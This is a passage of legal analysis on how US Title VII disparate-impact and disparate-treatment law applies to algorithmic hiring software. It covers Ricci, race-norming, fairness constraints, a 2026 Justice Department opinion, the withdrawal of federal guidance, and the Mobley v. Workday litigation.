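Kennedy limited the ruling in a way that is especially important for software. He wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it "to provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". He spoke well of New Haven's efforts to involve minority firefighters in the design. The city's mistake was to announce its criteria, let people prepare, and then void the results because of race.

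Employers may also try to attract a wider range of applicants. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) cites *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which an employer advertised a job nationally to get a diverse pool and then hired a woman. The Eighth Circuit held that the man who lost out had suffered no legal injury, because he had only faced more competition.

### Section 703(l)

Section 703(l), which Congress added in 1991, makes it unlawful at any stage to adjust scores on "employment related tests", use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress aimed it at race-norming, which meant scoring candidates only against others of their own race. For example, if a raw score of 60 beat 70% of Black candidates but only 45% of white candidates, an agency using race-norming would report that score as 70 for a Black candidate and 45 for a white one.

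*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) shows that courts have applied the ban broadly. The Fifth Circuit held that Shreveport violated it by separating civil-service exam scores by race and sex. The Seventh Circuit said that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score, or shifting scores until each group had the same average, would be race-norming. Physical fitness tests are an exception. The Fourth Circuit accepted a standard of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women because it considered them equally demanding, given the physical differences between the sexes.

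The section applies even when taking race into account would improve a test's predictions. Bent imagines a city whose written test predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, while its field test does the reverse. Weighting the tests differently for each group might identify better captains of every race, but it would still violate the section.

Kennedy used section 703(l) to support his ruling in *Ricci*. If an employer can't rescore a test by race, he wrote, it can't take "the greater step" of discarding it for the same reason. But discarding is not obviously the greater step, because it gives everyone the same result, while rescoring gives two people with identical answers different results because of their race.

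It is also unclear whether every hiring model is an "employment related test". Kim suggests that a model that scores people's histories, such as the information on a résumé, might not be one. An employer would be unwise to rely on this, because it may want to defend the same model under section 703(h) as a professionally developed ability test, and it could hardly call the model a test under one section but not the other. The general ban on disparate treatment would also apply even if section 703(l) didn't.

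### Whether race-aware design is disparate treatment

A model can produce unequal results even when race and sex are hidden from it. According to Stanford HAI, Amazon's experimental résumé reviewer did not distinguish between men and women, but it marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges because the company had hired few engineers from them. Designers need information on race or sex to find such problems, but legal scholars disagree about whether acting on that information is itself discrimination.

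Bent thinks that it often is, at least at first sight. In his example, an employer adds a fairness constraint (a limit on some measured disparity between groups) to its hiring model. A rejected applicant could say that the constraint changed his result because of his race. Bent nevertheless argues that such voluntary measures should survive both *Ricci* and the ban on race-norming. One possible defense is *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Supreme Court let a company reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers, who then held less than 2% of the plant's skilled jobs. The Court stressed that the plan was temporary and did not require firing any white workers.

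Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, raise a similar problem under the Equal Protection Clause, which binds government employers. They warn that judges will probably treat fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action", because courts have increasingly rejected fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. They propose relying on government contracting cases that have allowed explicit preferences. That defense looks weak, because one of the cases from which Kennedy took his standard was a contracting case that the city lost. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions did not concern Title VII, but it has made defenses based on affirmative action riskier.

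Kim objects to starting the analysis with affirmative action, because that puts a heavy burden of justification on designers who may not have discriminated against anyone. She reads *Ricci* as protecting people who had relied on an announced exam. A change for future applicants does not upset that kind of expectation. She also argues that a fairer model is not a departure from the correct one, because no single model is correct. Training a model on a different random sample of the same data can change some applicants' results, so a rejected white applicant may be unable to show that he would have succeeded if the designers had ignored race.

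Deborah Hellman, whose work Kim discusses, distinguishes collecting racial information from using it. In her view, collecting the data is not disparate treatment, even if the disparities it reveals later influence policy. This supports auditing a model by race, but it doesn't settle which corrections an employer may make. *Big Data Affirmative Action* argues that software could lawfully measure the harm done by discrimination and automatically correct for exactly that amount, for instance by raising women's pay. For hiring tests, this is hard to reconcile with section 703(l), which has no exception for accurate corrections.

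Kim is more persuasive about choices made before a model scores anyone, because Kennedy expressly allowed employers to consider fairness at that stage. But he started from the premise, broader than her reading suggests, that a decision made because of racial results is disparate treatment whatever its aim. Justice Scalia, who questioned in a concurrence whether disparate-impact liability was constitutional, thought that designing hiring practices to reach a racial quota would also be intentional discrimination.

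Kim's argument about the missing baseline is weaker if the employer replaced a finished model because of its racial results. A rejected applicant could ask for his application to be scored with both versions. If the old one would have advanced him, he has the comparison that Kim thinks is usually missing. When she wrote, she knew of no court ruling directly on race-aware model design.

### Five ways to change a model

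Suppose an insurance company tests new screening software on last year's job applications and finds that the software would advance 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.60. The company has not yet used the software to reject anyone.

The company's safest option is to choose among equally accurate models. The developers might train 20 versions that predict performance about equally well but have impact ratios from 0.58 to 0.81, and the company could adopt the one at 0.81. Every applicant would face the same formula and cut-off. At the third step of a disparate-impact case, the company could be liable for refusing such an alternative, so it would be strange if adopting it were also illegal.

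Removing a feature is almost as safe if the company has a good reason to distrust it. Kim gives the example of supervisors' ratings that are consistently lower for Black employees than for equally productive colleagues. White applicants have no right to benefit from bad data. Dropping a feature that predicts good work is riskier. If experience with insurance claims makes people better at the job, and the company ignores it only because fewer Black applicants have it, an experienced white applicant has a stronger complaint. The company would also be in a weak position if it let a program delete features correlated with race until the ratio reached 0.80, without anyone checking what those features measured.

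Sometimes the better correction is to change what the model predicts. Kim describes a health-care algorithm that used past medical spending to decide which patients needed extra help. Black patients used less care than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Researchers showed that predicting chronic illness instead kept the algorithm accurate and substantially reduced the racial gap. The insurance company could likewise predict how well people handle claims rather than whom its recruiters used to hire.

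Retraining with a fairness constraint is riskier. Ordinary training looks for the model with the least prediction error. One common kind of constraint adds a penalty for the gap between groups:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × gap

The developers choose λ, which sets how much accuracy they will give up for a smaller gap. Suppose model A is wrong about 20% of people and has a gap of 20 percentage points, while model B is wrong about 21% and has a gap of 8 points. If λ is 0, A has the better (lower) score, 20 versus 21. If λ is 0.1, B has the better score, 21.8 versus 22.

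Developers often use race only in training and leave it out of the finished model's inputs. Zach Harned and Hanna Wallach, whom Kim cites, see this as a good compromise, because the model doesn't use race to make its predictions. Zachary Lipton and colleagues object that the model may still favor a group through proxies. It might give extra points for colleges that many Black applicants attended, even if attending them has nothing to do with handling claims. That would help white graduates of those colleges and hurt Black applicants who went elsewhere. The law here is unsettled. A constraint is easier to defend if the designers can explain what unfairness it corrects, and hardest to defend if it simply forces equal selection rates, which looks like the racial balancing that Kennedy condemned.

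Group-specific thresholds are the riskiest choice legally. If white applicants need 70 and Black applicants need 62, a white applicant and a Black applicant who both score 65 get different results only because of their race. Section 703(l) forbids this if the score comes from an employment-related test. Separate models with different weights for each race raise much the same problem, even if they are more accurate for everyone.

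Timing could change the answer for any of these methods. Suppose the company has already scored this month's applicants and told 620 of them they will get interviews. It then looks at the racial results, switches to another version and withdraws some invitations. Unlike the New Haven firefighters, these applicants didn't study for months, but the company would still be taking opportunities from identifiable people because of race, much as the city did. It would need a strong basis in evidence that keeping the original results would make it liable.

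It might have one if nobody had validated the software and a study now showed that the scores did not predict performance. New Haven's decision to discard its exams was harder to justify because IOS had done the kind of job analysis that Duke Power and Albemarle had skipped. If the racial gap is the insurance company's only evidence, it would be safer to honor the invitations and change the model for the next round. The people whom the first version rejected could still bring a disparate-impact suit.

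## The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against disparate-impact liability

In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court decided what Title VII lets an employer do about a test's racial results, but left open whether the Constitution lets Congress put employers in New Haven's position. Justice Scalia predicted that the Court would have to face that question "sooner or later". In June 2026 the Justice Department gave its own answer in a legal opinion that would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that probably hide intentional discrimination.

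### Pressure to hire by race

The Equal Protection Clause forbids states to discriminate by race, and the Supreme Court holds the federal government to the same rule. The government may classify people by race only if it passes strict scrutiny, meaning it must prove a compelling reason and use race no more than that reason requires. In *Washington v. Davis*, the case about police recruits, the Court held that unequal results alone do not subject a neutral law to strict scrutiny.

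The objection to disparate-impact liability starts from this difference. Congress may not make employers hire by race, and under *Adickes v. S.H. Kress & Co.* (1970) the government may not "compel or encourage" private racial discrimination. But a company that may have to defend the racial results of its hiring in court can protect itself most easily by adjusting those results.

Suppose a retailer has 100 jobs to fill and gets 500 white and 200 Black applicants. Hiring by test score would give jobs to 80 white applicants (16%) and 20 Black applicants (10%), an impact ratio of 0.63. A validation study would cost $200,000 and might fail. If the retailer instead hires five more Black applicants and five fewer white applicants, the rates become 12.5% for Black applicants and 15% for white applicants. The ratio rises to 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule at no cost to the company. The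 retailer would then have denied five white applicants jobs because of their race, without any official having to order it.

But this swap is disparate treatment, which Title VII also forbids, and the five could sue. If the test has a pass mark, the swap may not protect the retailer, because under *Teal* a Black applicant who failed can still challenge the test. Many laws give people a reason to cheat. An income tax gives people a reason to hide income, but few would say it compels fraud. The objection is stronger against the federal agencies, whose bottom-line policy does reward the retailer for the swap.

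### Scalia's question and Kennedy's limits

Scalia made the constitutional argument in his *Ricci* concurrence, which no other justice joined. He thought the disparate-impact provisions put a "racial thumb on the scales" because they require employers to look at the racial outcomes of their policies and act on them. He reasoned that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not require employers to do so. He considered whether the provisions could be defended as an "evidentiary tool" to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, but doubted it because they give no defense to an employer that acted in good faith.

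Justice Kennedy's majority opinion left the constitutional question open. He returned to it in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit had accused Texas of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black city neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

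Kennedy warned, however, that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions" and might lead defendants to adopt quotas. Plaintiffs had to meet a "robust causality requirement" by tracing the disparity to one of the defendant's policies. Defendants needed room to explain the valid interests behind their policies, and courts should remove only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", a phrase from *Griggs*. He compared the housing defendant's justification to business necessity under Title VII and wrote that disparate-impact liability had always had limits of this kind. He was therefore explaining why the existing rule was acceptable, but the Justice Department later used the same passages as a reason to narrow it.

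### Louisiana v. Callais

The Department's other main precedent is *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting case the Supreme Court decided in April 2026. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act had for decades prohibited election rules with certain discriminatory results, regardless of intent. To comply with it, Louisiana drew a second congressional district in which most voters belonged to a racial minority. The Court struck the district down as a racial gerrymander. As the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* explains, the Court held that Section 2 had not required the district, so the state had no compelling reason to use race in drawing it.

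The Court reached that result by reinterpreting Section 2, which now imposes liability only when circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, thought this was comparable to requiring evidence of discriminatory intent. The decision is an attractive model for opponents of disparate impact because the Court turned a statute about results into one about probable intent without striking it down.

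The Court's reasons do not transfer easily to private employers. Section 2 enforces the Fifteenth Amendment, which the Supreme Court reads as a ban on intentional discrimination in voting, and Congress may not enforce a constitutional right "by changing what the right is". Title VII reaches private companies through Congress's power over interstate commerce, which does not require a constitutional violation. Congress can forbid a warehouse to use a worthless test for much the same reason that it can set a minimum wage. *Callais* is more relevant to state and local employers, because Congress relied partly on its power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment when it extended Title VII to them in 1972. Even there, an employer that replaces a bad test for everyone is not sorting people by race, as a mapmaker does when drawing a majority-Black district.

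### What the Department concluded

On February 2, 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC had interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on June 9 that they were not. T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the office, and his deputy Joshua Craddock signed the opinion.

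The Justice Department relied on constitutional avoidance instead of concluding that the disparate-impact provisions must be struck down. Under this principle, if a statute has two reasonable readings and one raises serious constitutional problems, an interpreter should choose the other. Under the Department's reading, courts should use disparate impact only to find practices with a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer could justify a practice by showing that it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one.

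They added that the rule protects white people and men as much as anyone else. *Griggs* supports this, since Burger wrote that Title VII prohibits discriminatory preferences for "any group, minority or majority".

The new standards would greatly affect a case about the parcel company's reading test. The company could defend the test by pointing out that loaders read labels. A rejected applicant could propose a trial shift instead. But if each shift took an hour of a supervisor's time and the test cost two dollars, the company could refuse because of the cost, and the applicant would lose.

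### Diplomas and aptitude tests

Gaiser and Craddock list selection procedures that they presume to be job-related, including aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements. Duke Power lost *Griggs* over its requirements that workers have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests.

They explained this by arguing that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke had segregated its jobs and facilities and introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. They also cited Burger's reference to Aesop's fable of the fox and the stork, in which the host deliberately keeps the guest hungry by serving food in a dish the guest cannot use.

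The facts at Dan River were suspicious, but Burger accepted the lower courts' finding that Duke had no discriminatory intent and ruled against the company anyway. He used the fable to say that Congress now required a vessel that all job seekers could use. That requirement does not depend on the host's motives. If Duke had only needed a plausible reason, its vice president's belief that the requirements would improve the workforce would probably have been enough.

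Albemarle would have had an even easier defense, because the correlations in its study made the tests at least plausibly job-related. But the Supreme Court found the study inadequate.

The presumption is hardest to reconcile with the 1991 Act. Section 703(k) requires the employer to "demonstrate" business necessity, which includes carrying the burden of persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favor would relieve it of much of that burden. Gaiser and Craddock acknowledged that Congress had overridden *Wards Cove* on this burden. Yet their standard is even easier for employers to meet than the *Wards Cove* standard, which at least required a practice to serve legitimate goals "in a significant way".

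The Justice Department argued more persuasively that "necessity" does not always mean indispensable. The Supreme Court has sometimes read "necessary" to mean merely helpful, and Congress did not define "business necessity". These points support a lenient standard such as the First Circuit's, but they do not show that an employer can win without evidence that its test helps it pick good workers.

### Causation

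The statute already requires a plaintiff to show that a particular practice "causes a disparate impact", so demanding proof of causation is mostly existing law. The Office of Legal Counsel would apply this requirement strictly from the start of a lawsuit, so a plaintiff would have to identify the practice in her complaint and allege facts that make it a plausible cause of the disparity. An applicant rejected by software may not know at that stage whether the score, the cut-off or a question about work permits kept her out.

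Gaiser and Craddock did not discuss section 703(k)'s exception for processes whose elements are "not capable of separation for analysis", although it is part of the same rule and could matter greatly for opaque models.

The opinion also requires that the practice itself, "not external factors", have caused the disparity. Read literally, this could defeat the claim in *Griggs*. Burger traced Black workers' lower scores and graduation rates to segregated schools, which Duke did not run. Duke made a diploma a condition of the better jobs, and in *Griggs* it was enough that this requirement turned an educational gap into a gap in employment. If employers could blame every disparity on the schools or the labor market, almost no test would count as the cause of one.

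### Alternatives as a requirement

Under the 1991 Act, a plaintiff needs to propose an alternative only if the employer has proved business necessity, because the statute joins the two routes to liability with "or". The workers in *Griggs* and *Albemarle* won without proposing one.

Gaiser and Craddock instead argued that liability requires an equally effective alternative. They reasoned that an employer that turns down an option with no disadvantages may well want the racial effect, whereas one that turns down a costlier option probably just wants to save money. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer should win.

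*Albemarle* gives Gaiser and Craddock some support, because Justice Stewart treated the existence of an alternative as evidence of "pretext". Kennedy also wrote in *Inclusive Communities* that a court must find an available alternative before it rejects a business justification. But he was interpreting the Fair Housing Act, which has no equivalent of section 703(k). Gaiser and Craddock cited *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must match the original on cost, but Congress had deliberately excluded that decision from this part of the statute. They also cited the *Watson* plurality, which is better authority for the rule.

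### Whether Title VII can be a test for hidden intent

Other parts of the 1991 Act show that Congress thought a practice could be unlawful without discriminatory intent. For example, under the exemption for rules against illegal drug use, plaintiffs can win only by proving intent. Congress would have had little reason to write that exemption if likely intent were already the test in every disparate-impact case. The section on damages also distinguishes "unlawful intentional discrimination" from practices unlawful because of their disparate impact.

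Gaiser and Craddock could correctly answer that a significant likelihood of intent is less than proof of it, so the two kinds of claim would still differ. But constitutional avoidance lets courts choose only between readings that the words reasonably allow, and the definition of "demonstrate" and the word "or" leave little room for this reading. If the Supreme Court agreed with the constitutional objection but found that the text could not be narrowed this far, it would have to consider striking down the provisions.

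Applying the objection to all of Title VII is also a problem because it depends on the strict scrutiny that courts give racial classifications. Courts apply a less demanding test to sex classifications, and the women's challenge to the Philadelphia transit police's running test concerned sex rather than race. Gaiser and Craddock nevertheless proposed one standard for every claim under the statute.

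In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Gaiser and Craddock said they were not addressing those claims, noting that age is not a suspect class, meaning a trait whose use by government triggers strict scrutiny. An older applicant rejected by hiring software can therefore sue without having to answer this constitutional objection, although the age statute gives employers broader defenses.

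### The attack on the validation rules

The opinion criticizes the Uniform Guidelines partly for their length. An employer documenting a criterion-related study has to supply 34 items labeled "essential", compared with 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. Gaiser and Craddock, quoting Gail Heriot, called these requirements "incomprehensible" to a typical employer.

They also objected that the Guidelines expect an employer with unequal overall results to find out which hiring stage caused them, although Title VII gives the plaintiff that task. An employer must count its applicants by race to know whether the rules apply, so in their view the Guidelines bring race into almost every hiring decision.

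The complaint about complexity is fair, and Justice Blackmun made a similar one in *Albemarle*. A restaurant hiring three cooks can't be expected to calculate measures of dispersion. But courts have not always required a formal study, and the Guidelines offer content validity as a simpler method for many jobs. Employers can also count applicants by race without using race to decide whom to hire. In *Ricci*, Justice Kennedy allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone, and they can hardly do that without knowing how different groups perform.

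### Replies from former officials and civil rights lawyers

On July 1, a group of former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, called the opinion "legally flawed". Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law-firm alert, summarizes their statement. They argued that Title VII has covered more than employers' motives since 1964, because it forbids practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also said the Department had offered no evidence that disparate-impact law leads employers to make decisions based on race.

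Their main complaint about precedent was that the Department relied on Scalia's solo concurrence, which binds no court, and ignored how the *Ricci* majority had dealt with the same conflict within Title VII. Kennedy's majority opinion, which Scalia joined, had resolved that conflict with its strong-basis-in-evidence standard. That standard already makes the retailer's swap unlawful.

The former leaders went too far, however, if they meant that the Court has found no constitutional difficulty. Kennedy expressly declined to decide whether even a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Equal Protection Clause, and six years later he acknowledged serious constitutional questions. The Court has left the issue open, and Scalia's concurrence, though not a holding, is a reasonable source for the constitutional argument.

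The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) criticizes the Department for using *Griggs* to restrict the liability that case created, and for relying on *Wards Cove* even though Congress rejected one of its central holdings. The center also notes that *Wards Cove* concerned a claim based only on workforce statistics, whereas plaintiffs today normally have to identify the practice they are challenging. It adds that removing an unjustified requirement can help people of every race, as when an employer stops rejecting applicants who once fell behind on a student loan.

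Gaiser and Craddock would let courts infer intent from statistics and other circumstances. Regan Rush, a former Justice Department official, was therefore wrong to tell JURIST that the opinion treats discrimination as existing only "when someone openly admits to it" (*DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). The problem with the opinion's standard is that an employer could easily defeat the inference by giving almost any sensible-sounding reason.

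The former EEOC leaders also worried about software, calling disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. A vendor can nearly always say that its score is plausibly related to the job. If that were enough, an employer would have little legal reason to ask whether the score predicts anything.

### What federal agencies have done

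Agencies had begun to abandon disparate impact well before the opinion. In January 2025 the EEOC removed its 2023 guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In it, the agency had explained how to apply the four-fifths rule to software and warned employers that they could be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor had assured them it was fair. The guidance created no new duties, so removing it changed no one's obligations, but employers without specialist lawyers lost a free explanation of theirs.

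That April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). According to the Justice Department, the order rejects such liability because the liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. That is a poor description of Title VII, under which SEPTA, the Boston police and many other employers have justified practices despite large disparities.

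The EEOC then closed nearly all pending disparate-impact charges in September 2025. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* reports that in December the Justice Department published a rule that effectively ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money. The EEOC's enforcement plan, issued on June 4, 2026, five days before the opinion, formally puts intentional discrimination first, according to the National Law Review.

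After the opinion, the EEOC withdrew more of its guidance. On June 30 it voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which Gaiser and Craddock had also called unconstitutional. *Weber* and *Johnson*, the Supreme Court cases that allowed some affirmative-action plans, remain precedents. On October 28 the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on using arrest and conviction records in hiring, but said employers could keep lawful practices they had adopted in response to it.

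### The fate of the Uniform Guidelines

Federal agencies have been dropping the Uniform Guidelines one at a time. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to them from federal hiring regulations in an interim rule that took effect on July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis. OPM still requires federal employment practices to be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis, which is much of what the Guidelines ask for. In August the Labor Department published a rule, effective October 26, repealing its regulations for federal contractors, including those containing the Guidelines, HR Daily Advisor reports.

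The EEOC's own version matters most to private employers. The agency split its repeal into two rules, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). One would rescind the interpretive part, which explains adverse impact and validation. The agency listed it as ready for final action without having invited public comment. The other would end the duty to keep records of how selection procedures affect each group, and the agency must invite public comment before making it final.

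The rescission went to the White House for review in October 2026 (Law360). The agency had planned a final rule for November, but none had been reported by early December, so the Guidelines still appeared to be in force for private employers. As recently as June, the White House office that reviews regulations had extended the government's authority to collect information under them (DirectEmployers, 2026).

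Ending the record-keeping duty could harm plaintiffs more than losing the four-fifths rule. In *Wards Cove*, Justice White pointed to the records employers had to keep to justify making workers prove causation. The Justice Department now wants strict proof of causation, while the EEOC plans to stop requiring those records. If an employer deletes its software's logs, a rejected applicant may have no way to calculate a selection rate, although the employer must still preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

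Employers would also lose an official document to cite. They have used the Guidelines as an accepted method of proving business necessity, and good-faith reliance on EEOC guidance can protect them under section 713(b). Courts may still treat the validation principles as persuasive, because *Albemarle* and decades of psychological research support them.

### What the opinion cannot do

The Office of Legal Counsel can tell the EEOC what position to take, but it cannot amend Title VII, overrule *Griggs* or bind a judge. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to defer to agencies about what statutes mean. Gaiser and Craddock cited *Loper Bright* against the EEOC's old guidance, but it applies equally to their reading. The National Women's Law Center notes that in March 2026 a federal court in California rejected the Office of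 Legal Counsel's interpretation of the law that funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Private suits and enforcement of state and local laws can therefore continue. An employer that relies on the opinion takes a risk that may last for years. Under *Lewis v. Chicago*, each use of an unlawful cut-off can be a new violation, so a test adopted in 2026 could lead to a charge in 2029, when a different administration may be running the EEOC.

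The opinion also does not give employers the good-faith defense in section 713(b), which requires reliance on a written interpretation or opinion from the EEOC, not the Justice Department. The administration's most direct way to affect private suits would be for the EEOC to formally adopt the reasoning as its own. An employer that followed the EEOC's interpretation could then try to use the defense against private plaintiffs, even if a court later rejected that interpretation.

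For now, the opinion mainly gives employers arguments to use in court. In *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines*, the Center for Workplace Compliance expects employers to cite the opinion's reasoning in litigation. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that lawyers and scholars see the opinion as preparation for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. Overruling *Griggs* alone would not end disparate-impact liability, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The Court would have to hold section 703(k) unconstitutional or reinterpret it, as it did with Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in *Callais*.

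Some companies may already be auditing their employment practices less. Labor economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits in recent years. A company that skips an audit saves money, but it may not learn its impact ratios until a plaintiff's expert calculates them.

### The Montgomery County admissions case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admissions to selective public school programs in Montgomery County, Maryland. Parents accuse the school system of changing its admissions process to reduce the number of Asian American students. The new process did not classify anyone by race, so the case is about how plaintiffs can prove that officials adopted a neutral policy for a racial purpose.

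A similar dispute arose when Thomas Jefferson High School in Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped its entrance exam. Asian American students' share of admission offers fell from about 73% to 54%, while they made up about 49% of applicants. The Fourth Circuit compared the groups' success under the new policy and found no adverse effect on Asian Americans, who still did better than other applicants on average. Parents challenging the policy wanted a comparison with the old one, which would have shown a large loss. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, over a dissent by Justice Alito that Gaiser and Craddock cite. The ruling is precedent in the Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland.

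Both are equal-protection cases against public schools, in which plaintiffs must prove intent. The Montgomery County case is therefore not about whether Title VII may hold an employer liable for an unintended disparate impact, and a ruling for the parents would not change *Griggs* or section 703(k).

The Court's decision could still affect employers that redesign their tests. If the Court holds that a neutral policy is suspect whenever officials adopt it to change the racial balance, a white applicant might use the same reasoning against a company that replaced its screening model because too few Black applicants passed. The company would want evidence of another reason, such as a study showing that the old model predicted performance poorly. If the Court instead accepts the Fourth Circuit's comparison, such a claim would be harder to bring when white applicants still do at least as well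 as others under the new model.

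## Mobley v. Workday: suing the maker of screening software

The Justice Department's opinion does not stop private suits. The most closely watched one over hiring software is against a software vendor, not an employer. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California company whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. He claims that its tools disproportionately reject applicants who are Black, disabled or at least 40 years old. Workday denies this, and no court has decided who is right. The rulings so far concern whether a software vendor can be liable, who may join the suit, and what evidence the plaintiffs can get.

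### More than 100 rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He has worked in finance, IT support and customer service, and he has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. This account comes from the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin had to assume that his allegations were true.

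Hewlett Packard rejected Mobley for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Probably nobody read his application at that hour, but the timing doesn't show why the software rejected him. An employer's own rule about work permits could have produced a rejection just as fast.

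The plaintiffs now challenge three features, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes based on Workday's court filings. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with the job posting. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants whom recruiters might consider. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

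Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. Mobley had called Workday an employment agency without explaining how it helped employers recruit. *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (Law and the Workplace, 2024) reports that he also hadn't said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own or both. His only evidence of disparate impact was his own experience, and Lin found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging (quoted in Proskauer, 2024). It is harder for a plaintiff to identify a particular practice when one company writes the software and hundreds of others choose the settings.

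### An agent but not an employment agency

In July 2024, ruling on Mobley's second complaint, Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the federal age and disability statutes have similar definitions. Lin reasoned that if an employer hands a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, to another company, that company must obey the same law, whether it uses software or people to read the résumés.

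She did not extend this to all software. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program doesn't help decide whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did help decide, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable unless the vendor was. Her example is a good argument for holding vendors liable for disparate treatment. It is a weaker argument for holding them liable for disparate impact, because an employer can already be liable for the effects of a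 test it bought, whatever it knew.

Workday relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that supervisors are not personally liable as agents. Lin answered that the court had wanted to protect people with limited resources, and that employers closely control their supervisors but do not closely control Workday. The second point creates a difficulty because the law ordinarily defines an agent as someone who acts under another's control. Chang replies in *Algorithm as Agent* that control means having the right to give instructions, even if the employer seldom uses it. A Workday customer can switch a feature off, change its settings or overrule its results.

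Chang also argues that the EEOC's retreat does not weaken this theory. The agency filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* But Lin relied on the statute's text and earlier court decisions, not on the agency's guidance. The argument is sound but limited, and the Ninth Circuit has yet to rule on vendors.

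Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency. The statute defines an agency as a business that regularly undertakes to "procure" employees or job opportunities, and she read that word to mean "find". Mobley had found the jobs himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied. Fetch comes closer to finding candidates, but Workday did not yet own it when Mobley sued.

### Alleging adverse impact without statistics

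Mobley had no selection rates for any group, but Lin let his disparate-impact claims proceed because a plaintiff at this stage needs only plausible allegations. She compared his 100 rejections to one company rejecting 100 qualified applicants who shared his characteristics. She also cited the late-night rejections and his allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data.

The comparison favors Mobley because his applications largely shared one work history, while a hundred applicants would each have their own. If employers disliked something in that history that had nothing to do with race, age or disability, they might all have rejected him for the same lawful reason. The rejections were enough to justify looking for evidence, but they would not prove adverse impact at trial.

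Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. He may ask to restore those claims if he finds evidence of intent.

### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join Mobley's age claim. The age statute uses a collective action, which each person has to opt into, whereas a class action for money usually includes everyone who doesn't opt out. Preliminary approval has a low bar and allows the plaintiffs to notify other people. After both sides have gathered evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to apply a stricter test and break up the group.

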